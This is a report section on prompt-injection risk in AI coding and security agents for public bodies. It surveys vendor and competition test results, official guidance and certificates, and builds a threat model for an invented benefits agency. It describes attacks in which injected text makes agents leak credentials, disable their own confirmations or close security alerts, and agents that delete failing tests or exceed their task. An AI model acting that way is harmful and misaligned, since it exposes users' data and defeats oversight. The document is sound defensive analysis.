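A model that resists prompt injection when coding may not resist it in other uses. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with safeguards on, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. If a coding agent can also control a browser or desktop, its buyer needs results for that use as well as for coding.

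OpenAI published much less for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to VentureBeat, the system card has one figure for prompt injection, from a test of known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 and GPT-5.4 with thinking scored 0.998, where 1 is best. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, then 3.7% succeeded against GPT-5.5, about eighteen times the 0.2% that succeeded against GPT-5.4. The scores can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, because the attacks, the tools and the number of attempts all differ.

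### Tests by outsiders in 2026

Coding agents were the hardest to attack in Gray Swan's competition. Attacks on them succeeded 2.51% of the time, compared with 3.13% for agents operating a computer and 4.82% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which drew on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training. Competitors kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout and showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

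CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that competitors successfully attacked every model at least once, but also that the models differed sharply and the more capable ones weren't always safer. The competition covered models from 2025, most of them with thinking switched off, so its scores are already of limited use for choosing a product. It was also not fully independent, because AI developers helped to sponsor it and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors, although the two government institutes also took part.

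Newer tests give very different figures for the same models. *Trojan Horse* (2026) tested automated attacks hidden in repositories against the three GPT-5.6 models. Among attacks meant to steal or destroy data, at least half succeeded in every group tested. Each group had only 14 to 28 attacks, but the gap from Sol's 3.1% per attempt in Anthropic's comparison is too large to be due to chance. The two tests used different attacks in different settings, so neither figure is a general success rate for attacks on Sol. A buyer who plans to run the model on unfamiliar repositories has more reason to worry about the higher figure.

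*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* used real attacks that people had attempted, which makes it more realistic in one way. GPT-5.6 Luna complied with 8 of the 43 attempts (19%), and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra complied with none. But the attackers hadn't tailored their text to these models, so a good result shows resistance to today's ordinary attacks, not to a determined attacker.

Luna was also the least resistant GPT-5.6 model in Anthropic's comparison. The two tests used quite different attacks, so their agreement is better evidence than either rate alone. Small, fast models like Luna are a natural choice for an agent that reads every new issue on a public project, so organisations may save money by using a less resistant model where strangers can most easily reach it.

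## What do public authorities ask for, and what do existing certificates cover?

A public body that cannot run its own tests will probably look for official guidance or a security certificate. Authorities in several countries have published guidance on AI agents, but almost none of it is binding. The usual certificates mostly cover how a vendor runs its own systems, so they leave out much of what can go wrong on a developer's laptop.

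### Agents for low-risk tasks only

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the UK's NCSC, its counterparts in Canada and New Zealand, and two US bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering simpler options, such as dropping a repetitive process that adds little value.

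The agencies leave each organisation to decide what counts as low-risk, by classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. Correcting a spelling mistake on a website is a low-risk task, but an agent that does it on a developer's laptop may be able to reach cloud accounts and personal data. A public body should therefore apply the advice to the agent's permissions as well as its task. Few ordinary laptops would then count as low-risk, but a disposable machine with a copy of one public repository probably would.

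The advice is harder to apply to security assistants because the logs they read are often sensitive. The Directorate's separate advice on cyber defence is more permissive, since it allows some autonomous actions.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case. All five have parallels among coding agents:

| Risk group | The agencies' example | A parallel with a coding agent |
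|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent keeps broad access, which an attacker uses to approve payments | An agent can read every project its user can read |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old permission checks after an attacker compromises one of its components | A saved trust decision covers files that arrive months later |
| Behaviour | An update agent deletes firewall logs at the request of somebody with no right to ask | An agent deletes failing tests so that the rest pass |
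| Structural | Several agents pass errors and hostile instructions to one another | One pipeline stage changes the standing instructions for the next |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | The logs show only the developer's account |

The groups overlap. For example, the update agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, so narrowing those permissions would help at least as much as improving its behaviour.

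### Identity, privilege, testing and staged deployment

The agencies make more than 100 recommendations and don't rank them. Many are for the companies that build agents, so a buyer can only ask whether the vendor has followed them. The recommendations on identity and privilege are more directly useful to a buyer.

Each agent should have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to all others. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account doesn't meet this standard, because other systems record its actions as the developer's. The separate identities that Microsoft offers for some Security Copilot agents come closer to meeting it.

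The agencies also want an agent to have only the access its task requires, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions. They want systems to check permission at every request instead of once at the start, and organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. GitHub Copilot made such a change when injected text caused it to turn off its own confirmation requests.

The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs a person's approval. Automatic approval only partly fits this guidance. The agencies recommend a second agent to check new tasks against policy, but they also say a person should approve high-impact actions. A public body could follow both recommendations by listing in its central settings the actions that always need a person's approval.

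The agencies give network egress, meaning any connection to an outside system, as one example of an action for human review. Taken literally, this would interrupt a coding agent whenever it downloaded a package. A list of destinations approved in advance would be more practical, though it has the gaps described earlier.

The agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox first, attacking them in red-team exercises and repeating evaluations with different tools and levels of autonomy. They admit that current methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and say these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This fits the tests in the previous section, where the same model did well or badly depending on the harness and the attack.

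The agencies expect testing to miss things, so they want organisations to deploy agents in stages. An agent starts with little access and gains autonomy as people learn its limits, and the organisation takes some autonomy back if the agent fails. The agencies set no thresholds for moving between stages, so a public body has to choose its own, preferably before staff get used to the wider access.

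None of this is a legal requirement. The agencies describe the guidance as general material and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. It can still become binding in practice if a government adopts it as policy for its departments or a buyer writes parts of it into a contract.

### British guidance for an older kind of assistant

The UK Government's *AI Insights* deals specifically with coding assistants and is written for government developers. The version updated on 18 December 2025 mainly covers tools that complete code or answer questions in chat. It names models such as GPT-4 and StarCoder2 and describes switching assistants as turning plugins on and off.

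Several of its recommendations would still limit the damage from a hijacked agent. It advises departments to protect the main branch, require another person to review changes, keep production secrets away from development machines and release software in stages. The guidance also warns that using a coding assistant may be an unacceptable risk if a department develops and runs a service in a single environment.

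The guidance doesn't mention prompt injection, although in the same year a technical director at the UK's own NCSC explained why it may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. As a result, some of the advice protects less than it seems to:

- Developers should commit only code they understand. An agent can run a harmful command long before anyone commits anything.
- Departments should use only assistants from trusted vendors. The sabotaged version of Amazon Q was an official release.
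- Departments should work in the open, which the guidance lists among the practices that reduce risk. Open projects let outsiders find mistakes, but they also let strangers write text that an agent may read.

The last point is a reason to keep credentials away from any agent that reads what strangers post in public repositories, but it is not a good reason to close those repositories.

The guidance also contradicts itself. One heading calls the assistants' output "deterministic", meaning that the same request always produces the same result, but a later section warns developers not to rely on "non-deterministic outputs". The later section is correct for these products, so a single failed attack is little evidence that the same attack would fail again.

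The UK Government reasonably argues against an outright ban on coding assistants because staff may use them anyway without telling anyone. Irish officials have the same worry. *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), includes a survey in which 11 of the 12 respondents were concerned about unofficial use of AI, although 77 people were invited to take part.

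### Guidance that does cover prompt injection

NCSC-IE names prompt injection as one of the main threats to AI systems in public bodies. It also lists AI agents among the assets organisations must protect, alongside their data and networks. This is useful because a body that keeps an inventory of its agents can find out which ones hold powerful credentials. In one of NCSC-IE's invented scenarios, a criminal takes over the agents that process tax filings and uses them to approve fraudulent refunds and leak taxpayers' data.

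Its companion document, NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, turns the risks into questions for each stage of a system's life. Some of them go further than the joint guidance in what they ask of a supplier:

- Does the test plan include prompt injection where it is relevant, and has a red team or an independent third party examined the system?
- Is there a process for retesting the system after a model update, before it goes live?
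- Has the supplier provided a software bill of materials (a list of the components in its product), its record of issuing patches and independent assurance reports?
- Have the body and the developer agreed how they will work together during a security incident?
- When the body retires the system, has it revoked every key, service account and plugin registration?

The Irish guidelines are "advisory rather than mandatory", and neither of their two worked examples involves a coding agent. In the simpler one, a department of about 500 people introduces a browser-based assistant that sees only what staff submit. To guard against hidden instructions, staff may upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected. That rule might work for a letter, but no developer can inspect every file, package and web page that a coding agent reads during a task.

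In the United States, *Prompt Injections* (2026) is written for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. It comes from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes widely used security controls. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, 82% of 51 state and territorial technology chiefs said in a 2025 survey that their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. *Prompt Injections* also describes a demonstration in which Google's coding assistant Antigravity followed instructions hidden in a documentation page and sent code and cloud key data to an outside address that its default settings permitted.

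*New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (Center for Internet Security, 2026) gives the paper's main recommendations. They include adding AI systems to penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, and keeping an inventory of everything an AI tool can access. The Center also recommends that a person approve any code before an AI tool runs it, which for a coding agent could mean dozens of approvals in an afternoon. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers suggests that this rule would protect a public body much less than a sandbox would.

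The fullest official account of coding assistants is *Generative AI in Software Development*, completed in June 2026 by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large IT systems for borders, security and justice. The paper divides the security risks into three layers. The output layer covers insecure code the assistant writes, the input layer covers sensitive code and data developers send to it, and the agent layer covers attacks that exploit the actions it can take. These layers help a buyer see which problem a control addresses. For example, scanning the finished code for vulnerabilities does not stop an agent from leaking a password while it works.

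eu-LISA warns that connecting models to an organisation's systems through MCP servers effectively removes security boundaries that rely on keeping those systems apart. One compromised MCP server may then affect several systems, as in the Azure DevOps case, although there the server itself was legitimate.

Running a model in a local, isolated environment, which eu-LISA recommends as the most obvious way to reduce security risks, keeps source code away from an outside provider. A local agent can still read a poisoned repository and misuse any credentials it can reach. The agency acknowledges that local models also need expensive hardware and make the organisation responsible for their security. CaMeL, which eu-LISA recommends for problems in the output layer, restricts what an agent can do after reading hostile text. It therefore belongs in the agent layer and would not make the code an assistant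 writes any safer.

### ETSI's baseline and NIST's unfinished overlays

A technical standard would give buyers more precise contract terms than general advice. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a European standard from the standards organisation ETSI that sets minimum requirements for AI security. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the requirements cover the whole life of an AI system and everyone in its supply chain. arc42's summary of the standard, *ETSI EN 304 223*, includes indirect prompt injection among the risks that motivated the standard.

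The standard appears to be voluntary, since its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A public body can still require compliance in a contract. NCSC-IE based its guidelines broadly on the standard and refers organisations that need to demonstrate compliance point by point to the ETSI documents. A vendor that claims to comply should therefore be able to give evidence for each provision. But a baseline for AI systems in general is unlikely to settle details such as whether a trust prompt names the programs it will start.

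The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing security overlays for AI systems, which are closer to what buyers of coding agents need. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. NIST plans five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and another for systems with several agents.

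NIST does not appear to have published a public draft of either agent overlay, so vendors cannot yet comply with one. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, as updated on 20 October 2026, lists only the concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system. NIST renamed the project from "COSAiS" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, so buyers may see either name.

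In the meantime, the Center for Internet Security offers a possible substitute. Its *Applying the CIS Controls to Real‑World AI Environments* introduces separate guides to applying the center's existing controls to language models, agents and MCP. These guides are also voluntary.

### What ISO 27001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP examine

Vendors often answer security questions with a certificate. In the Irish example of a browser assistant, the department checks that the vendor has a current certificate "such as CyFun, ISO 27001 or SOC 2 Type II" and reads the reports. NCSC-IE recommends the CyFun security framework and expects certification to become available in Ireland in 2027. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 are international and much more common. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing cloud services.

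| Evidence | What the assessor examines | What a buyer should read |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing its security risks | The scope of the certificate and the list of controls the vendor applies |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the controls for a service worked over a period, usually several months | The description of the service, the failures the auditor found and the controls left to the customer |
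| FedRAMP authorisation | Whether a cloud service meets a set of controls drawn from SP 800-53 | The boundary of the authorisation and the services inside it |

This evidence is useful because a vendor that handles its publishing credentials carelessly puts every customer at risk, and an auditor may well examine how the vendor controls them. The assessments reduce such risks but don't eliminate them. AWS has long had all three kinds of evidence for many of its cloud services, and an attacker still got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q.

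The larger limitation is scope. Suppose a US federal agency installs a coding agent on its developers' laptops and connects it to a model in a FedRAMP-authorised cloud. The assessor will have examined the cloud provider's servers, including who can log in to them and how the provider encrypts data and installs patches. But the agent's harness runs on the laptop, which is outside the boundary of the assessment and also holds the developer's credentials, the MCP servers and the repository. The TrustFall and GhostApproval attacks both took place there, and could have done so even if the cloud service worked as its assessor described.

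An agency also has to check which product the authorisation names. A coding assistant may have its own entry in FedRAMP's online marketplace of authorised services, or its vendor may be relying on the entry of a larger cloud platform that hosts the model. The platform's entry doesn't automatically cover a program that staff install, and it may not cover every AI feature the platform sells. The agency should ask for the exact name of the authorised service and a diagram showing which parts of the assistant fall inside the authorisation boundary.

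Choosing an authorised cloud can weaken a public body's control over the agent on its developers' laptops, because Claude Code does not download its central settings when an organisation uses certain cloud providers. If the body chooses one of these providers for its certificates but doesn't install the settings on each device, its developers could be using a certified model service through an agent that the body doesn't control.

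ISO 27001 and SOC 2 have similar gaps. Neither requires the vendor to measure how often prompt injection attacks succeed. An auditor might confirm that the vendor has a process for handling vulnerability reports, but that would not show whether the vendor closes reports about misleading dialogs as "intended behaviour". Some vendors hire people to attack their assistants, and a public body should ask for those results separately rather than assume a certificate includes them.

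### What vendors must report in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds vendors of products with digital elements, which include software that people install, such as a coding agent. Most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market.

A manufacturer has to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect its product's security to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Severe incidents include attacks that could put malicious code into the product.

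| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and what they can do about it. The reports to the authorities are not public.

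These duties would have covered few of the cases described so far, even if they had been in force. The unauthorised release of Cline and the sabotaged version of Amazon Q would probably have counted as severe incidents. GhostApproval probably would not have triggered a report, because researchers found the flaw and nobody has reported an attack using it. The same applies to most of the other demonstrations. The Act therefore doesn't oblige a vendor to report a serious weakness within 24 hours merely because a researcher has shown that it can be exploited.

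It is less clear whether a vendor must report an incident in which a criminal exploits behaviour the vendor regards as intended. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so the vendor's own classification shouldn't settle the matter. But a vendor could argue that a model's general tendency to follow injected text is a known limitation and not a reportable vulnerability. The reporting deadline also runs only from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, and it may never become aware if the logs look like a developer's normal work.

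A public body may have reporting duties of its own. NCSC-IE asks Irish bodies to work out in advance which notifications an AI incident could require under the EU AI Act, data protection law and NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services. To report on time, a body needs prompt information from the vendor, which the Cyber Resilience Act guarantees only for some events. The Irish guidelines therefore recommend putting incident notification times in the contract. A body outside the EU has even more reason to do so, and could extend the clause to weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has yet exploited.

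## How does a public body write a threat model for one of these products?

Official guidance leaves each public body to decide which uses of an AI assistant are low-risk, and a vendor's certificate isn't enough to decide this. The usual method is to write a *threat model*, which is an account of how somebody could attack a system, what harm would follow and which controls would prevent or reveal the attack. Made Tech's *Threat modelling* quotes the NCSC's view that the techniques are most useful while people are still designing and developing a system. For a product somebody else has built, the closest equivalent is the period before staff connect it to anything.

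The Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* (2026) shows what a threat model can look like for a fictional UK department. It has a system diagram with 14 threat events, a table of threats, possible mitigations and a risk register. The unit sorts the threats using STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. These categories describe what goes wrong, and a hijacked coding agent could cause all six, so they don't help much in finding out how somebody might hijack it.

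Four questions are a better place to start:

1. Who can write text that the assistant reads?
2. What authority does it have at that moment?
3. Where can its output go?
4. What would stop or reveal misuse?

The first three answers describe the possible attacks, and the fourth describes the obstacles to them. The phrase "at that moment" matters because an agent's authority changes during the day, for example when a developer logs in to a cloud service. Output includes commands, messages, and decisions such as closing an alert.

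The team should answer the questions once for each use, since the same product can be harmless in an editor and dangerous in a pipeline. The UK Government's *Performing threat modelling* says that cyber security specialists should do the threat modelling with input from the delivery team. That input is essential for a coding agent, because developers know which credentials are on their laptops and which dialogs they no longer read.

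### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency, invented for this purpose, has 40 developers. They maintain a private system for handling claims and a public benefits calculator, whose code is on GitHub. The agency is considering four uses of AI:

- **Code completion.** The product suggests lines in the editor and has no tools.
- **A laptop agent.** It runs under each developer's account with automatic approval. The laptops hold keys to the private code and to a test database, which contains copies of real claims.
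- **A pull request reviewer.** This agent starts in the build pipeline whenever somebody proposes a change to the calculator. It runs the tests and posts a comment.
- **An alert triage assistant.** It reads login records, web server logs and suspicious emails that staff have reported. Of about 600 alerts a day, it closes about 500 as harmless and passes the rest to analysts.

### Three levels of attacker, and the insider

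Maloyan and Namiot define three levels of attacker, each with all the abilities of the one before. The agency's team adds a fourth kind, the insider:

| Attacker | Abilities | What this attacker might do to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Content injector (level 1) | Writes in public places, such as issues, pull requests and web pages | Propose a change to the calculator with hostile text in its description |
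| Tool publisher (level 2) | Also publishes MCP servers, skills or extensions | Publish a skill for testing web forms and wait for a developer to install it |
| Network attacker (level 3) | Also intercepts or redirects network traffic | Alter an MCP server's replies while a developer works on public Wi-Fi |
| Insider | Writes in private places and may use the assistants directly | Edit the agent's standing instructions in the private repository |

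The levels rank attackers by sophistication, which is a poor guide to danger. A content injector could do more harm through the pull request reviewer than a network attacker could through code completion. Level 2 may also be easier to reach than it sounds, because publishing a skill takes little effort.

Maloyan and Namiot assume that the attacker can't change the agent's system prompt, intercept the channel between user and agent, or reach the user's machine except through the agent. These assumptions limit their analysis to prompt injection, but a public body needs a broader threat model. The Nx malware was already running on its victims' machines when it tried to use their agents, so a threat model with only these three levels would not have covered it.

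It would also miss a dishonest employee. Benefits staff may want to look up a former partner's claim or approve a friend's. In the update-agent example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider asks the agent to delete the firewall logs. The request comes openly from a real user, so a filter that scans web pages and files for injections would not detect it. An insider at the benefits agency might also know which kinds of alert the triage assistant usually closes.

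The agencies point out that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, because it has legitimate access and may appear to be working normally. Some precautions against dishonest staff therefore also work against hijacked agents, such as keeping logs where neither staff nor agents can change them. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs.

### The agency's answers

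The table describes the invented agency before it adds any controls.

| Use | Who can write text it reads? | What authority does it have? | Where can its output go? | What would stop or reveal misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Colleagues, and authors of any outside code open in the editor | It receives the text of open files | The editor, and released software if a developer accepts it | The developer's judgement, code review and tests |
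| Laptop agent | Also authors of packages, web pages, issues and tool descriptions | Everything the developer's account can reach, including private code and copied claims | Any internet address, the repositories and the developer's chat account | The approving model; the logs show only the developer's name |
| Pull request reviewer | Anyone with a GitHub account | The pipeline's credentials, including a token for releasing the calculator | Public comments, any internet address and, through the token, the released calculator | Very little before the token leaves; pipeline logs afterwards |
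| Alert triage assistant | Anyone who can try to log in, visit the website or email a member of staff | It can read security logs and close alerts | The alert queue and the summaries that analysts read | An analyst who happens to reopen a closed alert |

The team needs to get its answers by inspecting the installation. In a first draft, it might write that the pull request reviewer can only post comments, because that is the agent's job. It would discover the release token only by listing what the pipeline's machine receives at the start of a run. If nobody can answer a question yet, the team should write "unknown" in the table and assume the worst plausible answer until somebody checks.

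A threat model needs more than one question, because the laptop agent in the table has the widest authority, but the triage assistant and the pull request reviewer read text from far more people.

### What the OWASP and MITRE lists add

A team that works only from its own table will overlook attacks it has never heard of. OWASP (2025) calls its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* "a clear starting point", and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The entries below are the ones that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe, and the second column applies them to the invented agency:

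| OWASP entry | Where the agency might meet it |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | A pull request's text changes what the reviewer does |
| 2. Tool misuse | The reviewer publishes a secret with its comment tool |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The laptop agent uses a developer's cloud login for something nobody requested |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An MCP server's owner changes a tool after the agency has approved it |
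| 5. Unexpected code execution | The reviewer runs a stranger's tests |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Hostile text stays in the laptop agent's standing instructions |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Nowhere yet, because the four products don't exchange messages |
| 8. Cascading failures | A wrongly closed alert makes the weekly security report wrong too |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | An analyst believes a confident but false summary |
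| 10. Rogue agents | The laptop agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved |

The four questions are mostly about attackers, so going through the list would probably add entries 8 and 10 to the agency's model. TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, also includes agents that misuse a tool because a request was ambiguous.

The list is less useful for judging likelihood. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors name an incident for six of the ten entries and write that "these are not theoretical risks". One of the six is the sabotaged version of Amazon Q, which they cite as an example of destructive tool misuse, although the sabotaged code never ran.

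MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a much larger catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as stealing credentials. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques including "Credentials from AI Agent Configuration" and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", whose names could almost describe steps in an attack on the agency's reviewer.

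ATLAS also labels the maturity of each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Realized means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident. A team with a long list of possible attacks can start with the realized techniques, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter for finding them. Cunningham and Dotter's project contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. A threat model should therefore record which release the team used.

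ATLAS can also be used to find *chokepoints*, the techniques that attackers rely on. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE looked for them by mapping incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The benefits agency can do the same on a small scale. An attacker can steal a credential through the laptop agent or the reviewer only if that agent can reach one, so removing credentials would help with both. It would not help with the triage assistant, because an attacker can exploit that assistant even if it has no credentials.

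The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both organisations' material for threat modelling, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's separate 2025 list for language models may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. That is a little harsh on ATLAS, which already included techniques for agents by then. OWASP had also published its agentic list. But even a longer general list would not show that a particular agency's pipeline holds a release token, or that its test database is full of real claims. *Understanding risks*, from the UK's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG), gives finding threats "unique to your service" as a reason for threat modelling.

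A high score against a list can also hide weak defences. The MITRE centre that published Sundar's post makes this point about MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue in a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon. A team could tick "exfiltration" because it has a firewall, even if the firewall allows traffic to GitHub, where the reviewer posts its comments. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) makes a fair case for using ATLAS anyway. The consultancy has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

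### From a pull request to stolen credentials

The first path starts with a content injector and goes through the pull request reviewer. The last column shows which controls block the path and which only make the attack less likely to succeed.

| Step | Control at this step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger proposes a change containing hostile text | None, because the agency wants outside contributions | – |
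| 2. The pull request starts the agent, which reads the text | A member of staff must approve each run | Less likely, though staff may miss hidden text |
| 3. The model follows the text | A more resistant model and an injection filter | Less likely |
| 4. The agent obtains the release token | The agent's machine holds no credentials | **Breaks the path** |
| 5. The agent sends the token out | A separate program posts comments in a fixed format, and the firewall blocks everything else | **Breaks the path**, if no other outlet exists |
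| 6. The attacker uses the token to release an altered calculator | The release service requires a second person's approval | **Breaks the path**, if that person checks the release; an unexpected request also reveals the theft |

In steps 2 and 3, an event in the victim's environment sets off the injection, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee to ask the agent for anything. MITRE's *Triggered* describes this ATLAS technique.

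The control at step 4 deserves priority because it doesn't depend on the model and takes little away from the agency's work, since a reviewer doesn't need a release token. The controls at steps 5 and 6 are still worth having in case somebody later gives the pipeline a new credential without telling the security team.

The laptop agent is harder to protect at step 4. A developer's agent usually needs to fetch private code and submit changes, so the agency can't remove every credential. The agency can replace the developer's keys with a key that works for only one repository, run the agent on a disposable machine and fill the test database with made-up claims. An attacker could still steal that repository's code or tamper with a change the agent submits, but could no longer get the copied claims through the test database.

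### From a log entry to a suppressed alert

The second path starts with an intruder who has stolen an employee's password and wants to stay unnoticed.

| Step | Control at this step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The intruder logs in and leaves a false explanation in a field that the system records | A second login factor | Stops many intruders, whether or not the agency uses AI |
| 2. The monitoring system raises an alert | Fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts | **Breaks the path** for those alerts |
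| 3. The assistant reads the explanation | The system marks the field as untrusted | Less likely |
| 4. The assistant closes the alert as planned maintenance | A program rejects that reason unless the maintenance register has a matching entry | **Breaks the path** for this excuse, if the intruder can't edit the register |
| 5. No analyst looks, and the intruder opens claimants' records | Analysts check a random sample of closed alerts | May reveal the attack, usually late |

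This attack fits ATLAS better than STRIDE. MITRE defines defence evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which is the intruder's aim. In STRIDE, the team would have to choose between spoofing, because the explanation is false, and tampering, because the alert ends up with the wrong status.

The sample at step 5 offers less protection than a manager might assume. If analysts check 25 of the 500 alerts that the assistant closes each day, any one alert has a 5% chance of selection. Suppose the intrusion causes six alerts and the assistant closes them all. The chance that an analyst sees at least one is:

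1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

So the sample would miss the intruder about three times in four. Over several months, the agency can still use the sample to estimate how often the assistant makes mistakes, as long as the analysts recognise them. To catch a particular intruder, the agency would do better to have analysts review every alert about an account that can open many claims. This rule belongs in step 2 and does not depend on the model's judgement.

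Even with all these controls, an intruder who avoids the fixed rules and thinks of a different excuse could still succeed.

### Ranking the four uses

The team ranks the uses by how easily someone could start the attack, how bad the result would be and whether anyone would notice in time. Scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores would make the ranking look more precise than the guesses behind it.

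| Use | Rank before controls | Rank after controls | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request reviewer | 1 (highest risk) | 3 | A misleading review persuades somebody to accept a bad change |
| Laptop agent | 2 | 2 | Private code leaks, or a harmful change gets through review |
| Alert triage assistant | 3 | 1 (highest risk) | A plausible lie hides a real intrusion |
| Code completion | 4 | 4 | A developer accepts insecure code |

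Before controls are considered, the pull request reviewer ranks first because anyone with a GitHub account could attack it at any time, without help from staff, and could alter software that the public uses. The laptop agent has access to more, including the copied claims, but its attacker usually has to wait until a developer's work leads the agent to the hostile text. The triage assistant ranks below both because deceiving it doesn't give an intruder access, so the intruder must first get in some other way.

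Controls change the order because most of them work by removing authority. Without credentials, the reviewer can do little more than write a bad review. Controls reduce the triage assistant's risk less because it had little authority to begin with and must still read what attackers write. A successful attack on it also leaves nothing on an analyst's screen. Code completion stays last because it can't run anything itself and a developer sees each suggestion, although the agency still has to decide which files the supplier may receive.

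The top two places in the ranking after controls are debatable. If the agency keeps real claims in the test database, or lets developers turn off the sandbox whenever a build fails, the laptop agent should rank first. A team that sends most alerts to analysts anyway might also put the triage assistant second.

The "after" column is a forecast until somebody confirms that the controls exist and work. The UK Government advises teams to revisit a threat model once the controls are in place and to get feedback from people who weren't in the workshops. The Department for Education's *Performing threat modelling* is stricter and reserves validation for people who had no part in creating the model. The agency could ask another department's security team to validate the model and give it access to the installation as well as the document, because a reviewer who sees only the document can't discover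 a token that is missing from it.

The UK Government also suggests sharing the threat model with security operations staff. Without it, the analysts in this case would have no reason to suspect that some alerts never reach them.

### Changes that make the model out of date

UKHSA's *Threat modelling*, the UK Health Security Agency's rule for its own teams, requires a new threat model for any significant change, any new external service and any security incident, and at least once a year. With AI assistants, a change can be significant without looking like it, so the benefits agency names four that always reopen the model:

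| Change | Questions to answer again | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | All four | Developers connect the laptop agent to the chat system, so it reads messages from contractors and can reply to them |
| A new model version | 4 | The supplier replaces the triage model, and the new one believes excuses that the old one rejected |
| A new approval mode | 2 and 4 | An update lets the laptop agent run commands that used to need a developer's approval |
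| A new data source | 1, and sometimes 2 | The triage assistant starts reading the public complaints inbox |

A new model version doesn't change who can write to the assistant or which credentials it can reach, so the team doesn't need to redraw the whole path. The team does need to retest any step where it relied on the model's behaviour, such as step 3 of both paths. A control that keeps credentials off a machine works the same with any model, which makes the threat model easier to maintain.

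Suppliers can make some of these changes without the agency's approval. To catch tools that change after approval, OWASP recommends saving a copy of each tool's definition and comparing it with the current one. The agency could run the same comparison every night on the product version, model name, approval mode and list of connected data sources. It would report any difference to the threat model's owner, who might otherwise not learn of it until the annual review.

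## What evidence is needed before deployment?

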